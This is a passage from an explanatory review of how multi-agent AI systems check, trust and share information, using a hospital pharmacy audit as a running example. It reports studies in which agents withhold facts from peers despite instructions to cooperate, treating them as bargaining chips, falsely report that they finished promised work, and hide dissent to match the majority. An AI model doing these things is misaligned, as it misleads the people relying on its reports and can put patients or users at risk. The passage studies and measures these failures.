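Trust returned more slowly than it had formed. Models checked a teammate with a clean record less within a few games, but after a failure most had still not returned to that low level of checking when the eleven games ended. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.1 still checked less than they did with teammates they had no history with. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 2.76 checks over the ten reliable games after the failure, about as many as it made with unknown teammates.

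The agents also directed more of their checks at D when its failures came close together. When D failed in games 1 and 2, 57% of Sonnet's later checks were on D. When it failed in games 1 and 5, only 24% were, although the second failure was more recent. For Opus the shares were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks was almost the same in both cases, so clustering mainly changed whom the agents checked.

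The pattern isn't entirely consistent. When the two adjacent failures came in games 4 and 5, Opus aimed only 27% of its checks at D, a smaller share than when the failures were spread out, though this average includes the three games before the first failure.

Chen suggests that an agent summarizes two failures in a row simply as D being unreliable, but doesn't do this with scattered failures. The agents may also have had a reason to react this way, since a run of errors can indicate a lasting fault, though that reason weakens with each correct answer afterwards. In the pharmacy, a dozen errors on the night of the records move could keep the order agent suspicious for longer than a dozen scattered over the year.

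### Deaths from indecision

Across all runs in which D sometimes failed, Flash's agents made 5.61 checks per game and volunteered a password 0.86 times. Of these agents, 43.8% survived, and 99% of the deaths were random eliminations because nobody had volunteered. GPT-5.1's agents made 1.87 checks per game and volunteered 1.69 times. Their survival rate was 84.4%. Indecision caused 68% of their deaths, and wrong passwords caused 32%.

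The checks did protect Flash's agents from wrong passwords. The survival rates and causes of death together imply that wrong passwords killed about 0.6% of them per game, compared with 5% of GPT-5.1's agents. But indecision killed about 56% of Flash's agents, compared with 11% of GPT-5.1's.

Chen concludes that making agents check as much as possible is not a safety policy. This is right when waiting is dangerous, but the game's rules make waiting dangerous. Suppose an agent with four coins doubts one answer, which has probability p of being wrong, and expects nobody else to volunteer. If it volunteers now, it can expect 4 × (1 − p) coins. If it checks first, it pays a coin and has a one-in-four chance of being eliminated that round, so it can expect 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 coins. Checking is worthwhile only if p is above 0.44. Without the elimination rule, the threshold would be 0.25.

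The threshold for allergy claims in the pharmacy was 0.01. A teammate that was wrong once in eleven games would clearly need checking in the pharmacy, though it would be far too reliable to be worth checking in the escape room. Flash's habits could be close to right in the pharmacy on a quiet afternoon, when a pharmacist is free to answer. The death rates therefore don't carry over to other deployments, even if the method of measuring trust does.

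Distrust also may not have caused Flash's indecision. Flash may simply be slow to commit to an answer, and checking lets it delay answering. Across the six models, those that checked more tended to score lower, but six models are too few to separate the effect of trust from that of general ability.

### From the game to real work

The samples are small, since Chen ran each model only five times with a reliable D and ten times with each pattern of failures. The puzzles involve one- and two-digit arithmetic, so an agent that checks one can be almost certain of the answer, which is seldom true of a medical record. D doesn't react to being checked, whereas a real peer can explain itself or correct its mistake. The developers have since released newer models.

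No direct replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The closest follow-up, *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026), tested seven mostly newer models on 324 short scenarios. In each scenario, the model makes three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. The prompt states all the probabilities and costs, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at every step. Chen's experiment has no such standard, so it can show only whether checking rose or fell.

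Most of the newer models still checked their partners needlessly. In 32 scenarios, the model could pay to test its partner, but the test wasn't worth its price. Claude Sonnet 5 bought the test in 29 of these scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Of the 108 needless tests the models bought, 61 would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved a later decision.

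Chu and Huang also found that an agent can respond to its partner's record and still be badly calibrated. They gave models pairs of histories that differed in one piece of evidence, such as whether the partner's last job had passed inspection. Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its decision in all 36 pairs, but it made the right decision for both histories in only 31. In one pair, the best choice was a basic contract after a success and a performance contract after a failure. Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after the success and a guaranteed contract, which gave more protection than it needed, after the failure. By Chen's measures this would look like healthy trust, because the agent chose less protection when its partner did well.

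Counting checks can mislead in the other direction too. Sonnet 5 always paid for an audit of its partner in the seven scenarios where that was the best first move. In seven matching scenarios, it could have learned about its partner just by dividing the work so that the partner's own result was visible, but it never divided the work that way.

A low count may also have nothing to do with the peer. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six notes from an earlier project and let them look up the sources of two before deciding. One note stated that a discount had lost customers and must not be used again. Agents looked up its source in only about 20% of episodes, compared with 67% when the same note left out the bad result and the ban. In some versions, a newer record had withdrawn the ban, and agents followed the outdated note in about three-quarters of those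 episodes. They seem to have left the note unchecked because it read as settled. When they could look up four sources instead of two, they checked that note's source 89% of the time.

To show that Chen's results apply to real work, a researcher would need to repeat the experiment on a job with a known error rate, assign the peer's record at random, and count only the checks on that peer. If the models that checked most in the game also checked most on the job, an auditor could use the game to screen models before buying them. To make the result credible, the researcher could follow Nakayashiki's study, which fixed its analysis in advance and then repeated the experiment with new wording, in a second business setting and on ten more models.

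### Measuring one pair of agents

An auditor can use the same method within a single deployment without waiting for that research. The pharmacy could apply it to the order agent and the record agent in five steps.

1. Choose a type of claim with a known error rate. The pharmacy uses "no penicillin allergy" claims, and a review of a large random sample puts their error rate at 0.2%. The sample has to come from an independent look at the records, because an agent's report that its work is correct is only another claim. In software, a script can often do this review, as in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026), which re-verified ten fixes that agents said they had made.

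2. Log every claim, whether or not the order agent checks it. Each entry gives the peer that made the claim, its exact wording, how busy the pharmacist was, and what the order agent did next. A request to the record agent to repeat itself counts as a check, because it also takes time. The wording and the pharmacist's workload have to stay the same in all the comparisons, since Nakayashiki's results suggest that either could change the amount of checking.

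3. Run the no-history baseline. The auditor sets up a test copy of the pharmacy with invented patients and a script that answers in the pharmacist's place, with the usual delays. The order agent gets its normal instructions, but the auditor wipes its notes before each claim.

4. Vary one peer's record. The test copy has two record agents, one for the surgical wards and one for the medical wards. The order agent's notes list 500 past claims from each and show which were wrong. The auditor changes only the notes about the surgical agent.

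5. Compare the checking with the justified level. With no errors in 500 claims, the order agent can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.6%. Even with one error, it can be about 95% confident that the rate is below the 1% threshold. In both cases, it should only spot-check about one claim in twenty. With fifteen errors, it should check every claim.

Suppose the auditor does 20 runs for each version of the notes, with the same 50 new claims from each record agent in every run, and gets these invented results:

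| Notes on the surgical agent | Surgical claims checked | Justified level | Medical claims checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no notes on either agent) | 60% | n/a | 60% |
| No errors in 500 | 25% | 5% | 25% |
| 1 error in 500 | 55% | 5% | 25% |
| 15 errors in 500 | 70% | 100% | 45% |

The first row has no justified level because an agent that knows nothing about a peer may be right to check everything the peer says. The baseline shows how the agent behaves without a record and isn't a target.

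By Chen's first measure, the order agent trusts a reliable peer, because a clean record cuts its checks from 60% of claims to 25%. But it should check only 5%, so 20 checks per 100 claims are residual distrust. Each brings a net loss of 72, for a total of 1,440. After a single old error, the excess rises to 50 checks per 100 surgical claims, and the total loss rises to 3,600. This suspicion is targeted, since the order agent treats the medical agent as before.

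The last row shows the opposite error, too little checking. When 3% of claims are wrong, each skipped check loses 180 on average, and the order agent skips 30 checks per 100 claims, for a loss of 5,400. It also checks more of the medical agent's claims, although that agent's record is still perfect. If the pharmacy had tested only the first three versions of the notes, it might have told the order agent to check less in every case, which would have worsened the error that causes the largest loss.

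The auditor should treat each run as one observation when calculating the margin of error, because the claims in a run share the same notes and so aren't independent. The auditor should also swap the notes, giving the medical agent the record with the error and the surgical agent the clean one. If the extra checks don't move to the medical agent, something other than the record is causing them, such as the kind of patients on surgical wards.

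In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) used a similar swap on two small models they had trained to answer questions with advice from two peers. One peer had always been right in the past and the other always wrong. In the test, the reliable peer gave the wrong answer and the unreliable one gave the right answer. A model that relied on the peers' records should have done much worse, but accuracy changed by at most about 11 points and sometimes rose, so the models made little use of the records they were given.

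If the order agent's notes are the problem, the pharmacy could try giving it the record agent's true error rate, but this may not be enough. When Chu and Huang gave models the exact probabilities in 24 of their scenarios, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its decisions and made three right ones wrong, while Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six and made five wrong. The pharmacy should repeat the measurement after the change, including the version with fifteen errors.

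## Information withheld or ignored

Distrust can also change what agents send each other and how they use what they receive, and counting checks does not measure these effects. The harm is greatest when distrust affects a *decisive fact*, which is information that one agent holds and that would change the group's decision.

Suppose a doctor prescribes co-amoxiclav, which contains a penicillin, for a patient whose allergy list is empty. The record agent finds the line "lips swelled after amoxicillin, 2019" in an old ward note, which nobody copied to the list. The order agent places the order if the record agent doesn't send the note, or if the record agent sends it and the order agent gives it too little weight. The patient gets the same dangerous drug either way, so an auditor has to check the message log to see which agent failed.

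Distrust can make the record agent withhold the note in two ways. It may doubt how the order agent will use the note. Perhaps the order agent once reacted to a vague note about a rash by cancelling an antibiotic and ordering nothing in its place, so the record agent now keeps uncertain notes back. Or it may expect the order agent not to believe it. If the order agent queried its last ten notes, the record agent may stop sending any it can't prove, in which case one agent's needless checks have caused the other's silence. (Warnings meant for a human are covered under "Missed escalations and failed handoffs".)

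Distrust can also make the order agent discount a lone source. The prescription and the ward's summary both read "no known allergies", and only the record agent disagrees, so the order agent counts two against one. But the doctor and the ward both copied the empty list, so each side has only one source. Coding agents that ignore a partner's announced changes may be making a similar mistake (see "Duplicated and contradictory actions"). Discounting a lone source is sometimes right, as with the lying scout in Anthropic's experiment.

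Both failures also happen without distrust. The record agent may not realise that the note matters, and the order agent may overlook it in a long message.

### Sharing that costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studies agents that lose nothing by sharing information, which removes an obvious motive for withholding it. Ten agents running the same model worked together for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces. A public directory showed who held each piece. Agents could send unlimited requests and replies without penalty, and a sender kept its own copy of anything it shared.

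Each agent earned revenue only from the tasks it finished itself, so sending information to others neither helped nor hurt it. But every agent was instructed to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system. The best policy was to request all missing information, send whatever others asked for, and submit each task as soon as it was ready. A script that followed this policy finished 204 tasks.

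Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from inability. In one version, the software requested every missing piece, and the model decided whether to send it. In the other, the software answered every request truthfully, and the model only had to ask for the right pieces and submit its tasks. The table shows the tasks finished as a percentage of the script's total.

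| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The first three models did well when the software answered for them but badly when they had to answer themselves, so Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models withheld information. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared information readily but was bad at asking for it. A model's general ability did not predict how well its group did.

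The evidence of withholding is good for GPT-5-mini and o3, which answered only 45% and 60% of requests in the normal game, but weak for o3-mini, which answered 95%. Automating the requests made o3-mini's groups perform much worse, and the share of ready tasks they submitted fell from 95% to 61%. Submitting a ready task doesn't involve sharing, so the model may have been unable to handle so many automatic requests.

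Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies:

- A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, raised o3's total from 34 tasks to 100 and GPT-5-mini's from 79 to 137.
- Spelling out the best policy in the prompt raised GPT-5-mini's total to 157 and o3's to 63. DeepSeek-R1's total rose from 94 to 166.
- Hiding the other agents' revenues, along with public system messages and the agent's own earlier reasoning, raised GPT-5-mini's total by 49% and o3's by 22%. Sonnet 4's total fell by 15%, though this is within the margin of error.

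According to one paper, explicit instructions help models that lack skill, while bonuses help models that withhold information. GPT-5-mini doesn't fit this neatly, because it withheld information but gained more from the instructions than from the bonuses. Someone running a deployment could reasonably try the instructions first, since they only require a change to the prompt.

### Distrust, competition or a misread rule

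To find out why the agents withheld information, Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of the agents' private reasoning notes for phrases about withholding, bargaining and putting one's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39% of o3's notes and 8% of GPT-5-mini's, but in none of Sonnet 4's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no trading.

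This looks more like competition than distrust, but the search could not have measured distrust because it had no category for it. An agent that wants something in return before it shares may doubt that its peer would otherwise reciprocate. Another o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything, so it could keep what it needed. It seems to have misread the rules, since it would have kept its copy even after sending it.

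The game also gives a distrustful agent little reason to withhold information. A sender loses nothing if the recipient misuses a piece, and only the recipient is penalized for using a false one. Distrust should therefore make agents doubt what they receive rather than refuse to send. o3's output almost tripled with the bonus, although the bonus made no agent more trustworthy. A bonus could outweigh some distrust, so this doesn't rule distrust out, but bargaining and indifference explain most of the results better. An auditor who finds that an agent withheld a fact should not assume that it distrusted its peer.

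### When the shared facts mislead

The agents in that game knew what their peers needed. In many deployments, one agent holds a decisive fact that the others don't ask for because they don't know it exists. Psychologists study this problem with the *hidden-profile task*, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. In this task, the facts that every group member knows favour a wrong option, but the facts that individual members hold privately favour the right one when combined.

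Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents choose between a hill, a town reached by a tunnel and a city reached by a bridge. All four know that the city has hotels with supplies, that the town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to the hill. Each also knows one other fact:

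- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading to the tunnel.
- A fire is blocking the truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the group should take the driveway up the hill. None of them looks important on its own.

On 65 such tasks, groups running 15 different models chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Human groups also had difficulty with three of the tasks, getting 38.5% right after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which human groups spent much more time on shared facts than on private ones.

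Li and colleagues found that agents could use a private fact once someone had stated it. They attribute the failure to agents not considering that others might have different information, a possibility the instructions never mentioned. A simple communication protocol improved the results substantially. This suggests that the agents failed more because they didn't know who knew what than because they distrusted each other.

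Anthropic reported similar results for newer models in August 2026. Groups of four agents chose between two options in areas such as hiring, investment and property, with 400 episodes per model. The better option won a majority, meaning at least three votes, in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 groups and in 17 to 36% with groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Random voting would have given the better option a majority 31% of the time, so discussion gave the other models' groups little or no advantage over chance.

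Anthropic notes that success takes two steps. The holder of a fact has to recognise that it matters, and the others have to trust the holder over the apparent consensus. The scores record only the final vote, so they don't show which step failed. Distrust could explain at most the gap between the groups' scores and the single agent's, and it may explain none of it. An experimenter could isolate the second step by posting every private fact to the group under its holder's name before the discussion. Any remaining errors would then come from how the agents used the facts.

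### Silence and conformity

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, separate silence from failure to use what others say. In each round, they compared an agent's public answer with its reply to a private query, which stated that nobody else would see the reply. They estimated three rates:

- c, how often an agent that disagrees with the visible majority gives the majority's answer in public
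- a, how often an agent that does this also gives the majority's answer in private
- γ (gamma), how often agents that see dissent switch from a wrong answer to the right one, minus how often they switch the other way

In the model, a small correct minority grows only if the rate at which voiced dissent corrects agents, (1 − c) × γ, exceeds the rate at which the majority converts them, c × a. Here c is how often agents hide their dissent, and it must be below γ / (γ + a). If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, discussion can correct a wrong majority as long as agents hide their dissent less than about 55% of the time.

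On three of four benchmarks in tests with nine models, discussion helped less the further c was above this threshold. Instructing agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and instructing them to value cohesion increased it. When Mansuri and colleagues forced agents to always follow the majority, the benefit of discussion nearly disappeared. Forcing agents to always state their own view helped only one of the four models tested, because the others already gave the same answers in public and in private.

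An auditor shouldn't read c as a measure of distrust, because it includes agents that the majority honestly persuaded, whose private answers changed too. Distrust of the group's reaction could explain only the cases where an agent's public and private answers differ, which make up c × (1 − a) of the opportunities to dissent.

An agent that gives in to the majority may also be trusting its peers too much. Zhou and colleagues found that models relied on their peers' opinions even when these contradicted the models' own knowledge. If the order agent ignores the record agent's note because two other sources disagree, it could be trusting the record agent too little or the others too much. The auditor can rerun the case without the other two sources. If the order agent then acts on the note, it probably ignored the note the first time because it deferred to the majority.

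Agents also withheld less when their private fact was strong. They withheld least on the benchmark where each fact ruled out an option, and most on medical cases where the private facts were mostly neutral. Models that reason before answering tended to share facts that supported their own answer and withhold those that contradicted it. A record agent that already believes a patient has no allergies might therefore leave out an old ward note that says otherwise, without distrusting anyone.

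### Training agents to share

If part of the problem is a lack of skill, training should help. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on a game in which agents each see part of a table of ratings and have to find the best option. They scored each message by how much it should raise the listeners' confidence in the right answer. For example, a rating that raises the probability of that answer from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners is worth two bits, one for each listener. Repeating what everyone knows scores zero. They also rewarded agents for asking useful questions and for using what they heard.

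On Li and colleagues' hidden-profile tasks, Qwen3-8B agents disclosed 68.5% of their private facts before training and 74.3% afterwards. The share they disclosed in their first message rose from 61.1% to 69.0%, and group accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. Across three sets of tasks and all three models, the share of conversations in which agents ignored a teammate's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%. The training did not teach agents whom to trust, so the gains suggest that some of the original failures came from poor communication habits.

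Disclosures are also hard to count. The models shared more facts after training, but another model acting as judge found withholding in 18.7% of conversations, compared with 18.5% before. Before training, Qwen3-4B agents seemed to disclose only 24.5% of their facts on the hidden-profile tasks, yet their groups were as accurate as Qwen3-8B's. The count may have missed some disclosures, because a fact counted as disclosed only if the message contained at least 60% of its main words. By this rule, a record agent that wrote "avoid penicillins" would not count as having disclosed the swollen lips. An auditor should therefore have a person read a sample of the messages before relying on an automatic count.

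### Right order, wrong picture

Suppose the doctor had prescribed an antibiotic unrelated to penicillin. The order agent could ignore the allergy note and still place the right order. But its own notes would list no allergies, and that mistake could injure the patient if someone prescribed a penicillin a month later.

In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in healthcare and disaster response. They divided the facts of each case among several agents, gave one agent misleading evidence, and added false facts to the information all agents shared. On average across 21 combinations of model and setting, the groups answered 64.7% of questions correctly, but identified the misled agent only 14.3% of the time and scored 43.1% on reconstructing the facts.

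To see whether the leftover errors mattered, Wan and colleagues took 100 healthcare cases in which the group had answered correctly but still held false information. They asked for a broader clinical plan in each case, and 43% of the plans were inconsistent with plans based on the correct facts.

These agents faced false evidence, so some caution was justified, and many of the errors came from too little doubt. A version without false information is closer to a good-faith deployment. In one of the healthcare settings, dividing true facts among GPT-4o agents lowered their share of correct answers from 94.3% to 87.8%, but their score for reconstructing the facts fell much further, from 88.2% to 58.0%. An auditor who looked only at wrong orders would therefore miss most of the lost information. The pharmacy can catch more of it by regularly comparing a sample of the order agent's notes with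 the patient records.

### Counting disclosure and uptake

An auditor needs three measures to locate the failure:

- The disclosure rate is the share of decisive facts that the holder sends before the decision.
- The delay is the time between the moment when the holder has the fact and knows about the pending decision, and the moment when it sends the fact.
- The uptake rate is the share of facts disclosed in time that change the decision.

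In this invented example, the pharmacy's auditor reviews three months of orders and finds 230 where the patient's record contained a fact that should have changed the order. In 30 of them, the record agent never opened the relevant note. These are search failures, because an agent can't withhold what it hasn't found. The other 200 divide as follows:

| What happened to the fact | Orders |
|---|---|
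| Sent in time, and the order changed | 119 |
| Sent in time, but the order stayed the same | 21 |
| Sent after the order | 20 |
| Never sent | 40 |

The disclosure rate is 140 / 200, or 70%, and the uptake rate is 119 / 140, or 85%, so the facts changed 59.5% (0.70 × 0.85) of the orders they should have changed. In 60 of the 81 failures, the record agent didn't send the fact in time. If it had sent every fact in time and uptake had stayed at 85%, about 51 more orders would have been right. Perfect uptake at the same disclosure rate would have corrected only 21.

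The auditor should compare the delay with the time available. If the order agent usually places an order ten minutes after the prescription arrives, a four-minute delay does no harm, but a twelve-minute delay is as bad as never sharing the fact. A low average delay could hide the 20 facts that arrived too late, so the auditor should report those separately. The auditor should also confirm that the fact caused the change, since the order agent may have switched drugs only because the first was out of stock.

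These rates show which side failed and how often, but not why. The 40 unsent facts may include some the record agent considered unimportant, some it expected the order agent to doubt, and some it was right to withhold.

### Confidential facts

Suppose the record agent finds a penicillin reaction in the notes of a sexual-health clinic that was treating the patient for syphilis. The order agent needs to know about the allergy but not the diagnosis. The record agent can send "penicillin allergy, do not supply" and leave out the source.

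This protects both the patient and the patient's privacy, but a cautious agent can easily discount a warning with no date, symptoms or source. The pharmacy could instruct the order agent to stop an order on such a warning without asking for reasons, and let the pharmacist, who is allowed to open the record, settle any doubts. Even if no pharmacist is free, the order agent should usually obey the warning. With the earlier figures, ignoring a true warning loses 10,000 and obeying a false one loses 2,000, so obeying is better whenever the warning has more than a one-in-six chance of being true.

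The case is harder when the warning itself would reveal the secret, for example because it concerns an interaction with a drug that treats only one condition. The record agent should then send the details to the pharmacist and tell the order agent only to wait. Any harm from the delay is caused by the hospital's privacy rule, so the auditor should record it separately from harm caused by distrust.

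*DASH* (2025), a design for teams of people and machines, instead shares information in proportion to the current level of trust. This limits what a compromised member can learn, but it would work badly in the pharmacy. If a trust level of 0.8 meant that the record agent sent each fact with 80% probability, it would randomly withhold about one allergy warning in five. It would still send most of the diagnoses that the order agent has no right to see.

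Disclosing more can also make a group do worse even when privacy isn't at stake. In a trading experiment in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), agents received either coarse or full information about one another's preferences, values and costs. Full information lowered GPT-6 Sol's joint gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised GPT-6 Luna's from 68.9% to 79.0%. This is a reason to count only decisive facts as withheld information, rather than every message an agent could have sent. It doesn't justify withholding a patient's allergy, which is a fact about the patient and not about what another agent wants.

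The auditor can tell confidentiality from distrust by checking what the withholding depends on. A privacy rule depends on the type of fact and the recipient's access rights, so it should apply equally to all peers with the same rights. If the record agent stops sending allergy warnings after the order agent mishandles one, privacy is not the reason, even if the record agent says it is.

The auditor should decide which facts are confidential before looking at the outcomes. The pharmacy could list the facts that the record agent must send in full, those it must send as a warning without details, and those it may send only to the pharmacist. A fact in the last group counts as disclosed if it reaches the pharmacist in time. If 15 of the 40 unsent facts were in this group and reached the pharmacist in time, the disclosure rate would be 77.5% instead of 70%.

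## Duplicated and contradictory actions

Agents that share every fact they should can still work against each other if one doesn't rely on what the other has done or plans to do.

Suppose a patient is due a dose of gentamicin at 08:00. This antibiotic can damage the kidneys and hearing, so an extra dose is dangerous. A nurse gives the dose from the ward's own stock, and the record agent sees the chart entry and messages the order agent, "08:00 gentamicin given". The order agent can't open the chart. If it doesn't rely on the message, it orders the dose anyway, and another nurse may give it.

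Doubt about a peer's plan tends to produce contradictory actions rather than duplicated ones. The record agent writes that it is asking the doctor to replace gentamicin with a drug safer for this patient's kidneys, and that a new prescription will follow within the hour. The order agent doesn't rely on this and orders the next dose of gentamicin. When the doctor agrees to the change, the ward has two antibiotics for a patient who should get one.

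A double dose alone doesn't show distrust, because it can also happen when a message arrives late or the order agent loses track of the message.

### Actions that are safe to repeat

Engineers call an action *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Marking a prescription as checked is idempotent, but ordering a dose or paying a supplier is not.

An agent that doubts whether a peer has done an idempotent step can repeat it, which usually takes little effort and ensures that the step is done. Repeating any other kind of action is nearly always the wrong response to doubt. Suppose a missed dose causes an average harm of 2,000, a double dose causes 10,000, and the report "dose given" is wrong with probability p. Ordering another dose has an expected harm of (1 − p) × 10,000, and not ordering one has an expected harm of p × 2,000, so ordering again is better only if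 p is above 5/6. If p is lower, the ordering agent should check the report or accept it.

Repeating even an idempotent action can do harm if a peer has changed something in between. Say the order agent sets a standing order to 500 mg, and the record agent cuts it to 250 mg because the patient's kidney function has fallen. If the order agent sends its 500 mg setting again to be safe, it restores the higher dose.

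### Two coding agents, one program

Most measurements of these failures come from software, where tests can show whether two agents' work fits together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) contains 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents running the same model add different features to the same program. Each agent works in its own copy and can't see the other's, but they can send messages, which appear automatically in the partner's next prompt. Software then merges the two sets of changes, and a small model resolves trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

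The features are always compatible, because the experimenters wrote a joint solution for each set. But in 77% of tasks, the separate reference solutions clash when merged, so the agents have to coordinate. For comparison, a single agent also attempted both features alone. These are the success rates that the published counts imply:

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
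| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Khatua and colleagues summarise the first two rows as about 25% success for pairs, roughly half the rate for a single agent. On a subset of 46 tasks, success also fell as groups grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four.

Exchanging messages hardly improved agents' success rate. GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 27.9% of tasks with or without messages. Messages did help agents avoid editing the same lines, and the share of GPT-5 tasks that succeeded with a plain merge rose from 14% to 20%. But agents that agreed on where to edit often failed to agree on what the code should do. In one case, two agents exchanged more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. One of them reported the wrong default value for the other's new option, and neither noticed.

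To find the causes, the researchers read 50 failed runs by hand:

- In 42%, one agent had clearly announced its work, and the other carried on as if that work did not exist.
- In 32%, an agent broke a promise, or the pair never made their promises checkable.
- In 26%, they communicated badly, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered.

In a failure that closely resembles the double dose, an agent was writing a pattern to recognise a type of identifier and warned its partner not to add the same code. The partner added it anyway, with a mistake, and the faulty copy ended up in the merged program.

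### Results with newer models

In a later version of the paper, presented at a conference in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that the best models still fail about half the time on tasks where each agent can build its own feature alone, so weak coding can't explain those failures. Pairs of human developers working under the same constraints solved nine tasks in ten, compared with three in ten for the agents, which shows that dividing the work doesn't make the tasks impossible.

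However, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. If no agent could solve the broken tasks, the true success rates are higher than the table suggests, but the ratio between one agent and two is the same. Their system, in which agents adopt working rules and software enforces them, solved 371 of the remaining 469 tasks. On 47 tasks where they compared pairs with a single agent running the same model, the pairs solved 28 and the single agent solved 26. That difference is too small to show that pairs are better, but the result suggests that good rules can remove most of the penalty for working together.

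Without such rules, strong models still have trouble when their tasks conflict. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents separate requests, as if from two developers who hadn't spoken. On 50 tasks where the requests called for incompatible edits to the same code, one Claude Opus 4.8 agent with both requests succeeded 62% of the time. Two agents succeeded 16% of the time when they didn't know about each other, and 20 to 32% when they could exchange messages, depending on the method. When the second agent started only after the first had finished, the success rate was 54%.

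### Does a demand for evidence explain it?

Khatua and colleagues suggest that training models to demand evidence, as a defence against users who mislead them, may be part of the cause. An agent in a separate workspace can't see its partner's code, so it has to rely on what its partner reports. When one agent reports that it has added a function at line 50, the other can't verify this and proceeds as if the function weren't there. They call this the trust paradox and present it as a hypothesis.

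The largest group of failures fits this account, since the agents had received the information and didn't use it. But a simpler explanation fits equally well: agents fail to keep track of what their partner is doing. Khatua and colleagues define the group in similar terms, as a failure to model the state of the other agent's changes. An agent that reads a message and then spends dozens of steps on its own code could lose track of the message without ever doubting it.

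Some details favour the simpler explanation. Agents that disbelieved their partners would have had little reason to avoid the lines the partners said they were editing. In the duplicated identifier case, one agent warned its partner that separate additions would clash, and the partner replied that it would put both agents' code in its own copy. The partner seems to have believed the warning and chosen a bad remedy.

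Mediratta and colleagues provide stronger evidence. In one version of their experiment, they showed each agent its partner's full request and told the two to solve both problems together. Success on the colliding tasks rose to 56%, although the agents had no more proof of each other's work than before. In 85% of these conversations, the agents agreed on which of them would own the disputed code. This suggests that the earlier failures happened more because the agents didn't know each other's aims than because they doubted each other's claims, though the instruction to work together may account for part of the gain.

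Agents also can't distrust messages they haven't read. In the same study, agents had to fetch their messages. They never read about a third of them, and they read only 21 to 23% before making their first edit. Unread messages can't explain the *CooperBench* failures, where messages appeared automatically, but an auditor should rule them out before blaming distrust in any system where agents have to fetch messages.

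Showing agents more about a peer's work can make them more likely to discard it. Mediratta and colleagues had agents take turns on the same code. All of them could see the current files, and some could also see the history of who had changed what. Agents with the history wiped out most of the previous agent's additions in 30% of changes of turn, compared with 15% for agents without it. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook a peer's edits for a failed attempt at their own task because they didn't know what the edits were for.

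The broken promises count against the hypothesis in another way. One agent promised to add a check at certain lines and later reported that it had done so. Its partner relied on this report, but the check was missing from the merged program. More suspicion would have helped here. If agents often report work they haven't done, a partner that discounts such reports may be well calibrated.

How often that happens is unknown. The 32% is a share of failed runs, not of promises, and includes pairs that never made a checkable promise. To calculate p for a claim such as "I have added the check", a researcher would have to count every such claim, including those in successful runs, and find out how many were false.

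Models can also rely on their peers' reports too readily. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which peers gave outdated or contradictory accounts. Weaker models tended to follow the misleading report, while stronger ones checked the screen. The idea that training makes models discount their peers therefore remains unproven, and poor tracking of the partner's work explains more of the present evidence.

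### Avoiding conflict by working apart

Agents can avoid contradicting each other by collaborating very little. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours, with a discussion forum and a shared code repository. It measured the share of proposed changes that the agents merged into the main program, and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents.

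Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents often edited the same files and made conflicting changes. In groups of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, and left most unmerged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but the typical agent wrote nearly all of its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high sharing. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were poor.

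Anthropic didn't test why the agents worked separately. They may have avoided relying on each other's code, or just divided the work sensibly. Either way, an auditor who counted only conflicts would score these groups highly, even though they had barely cooperated.

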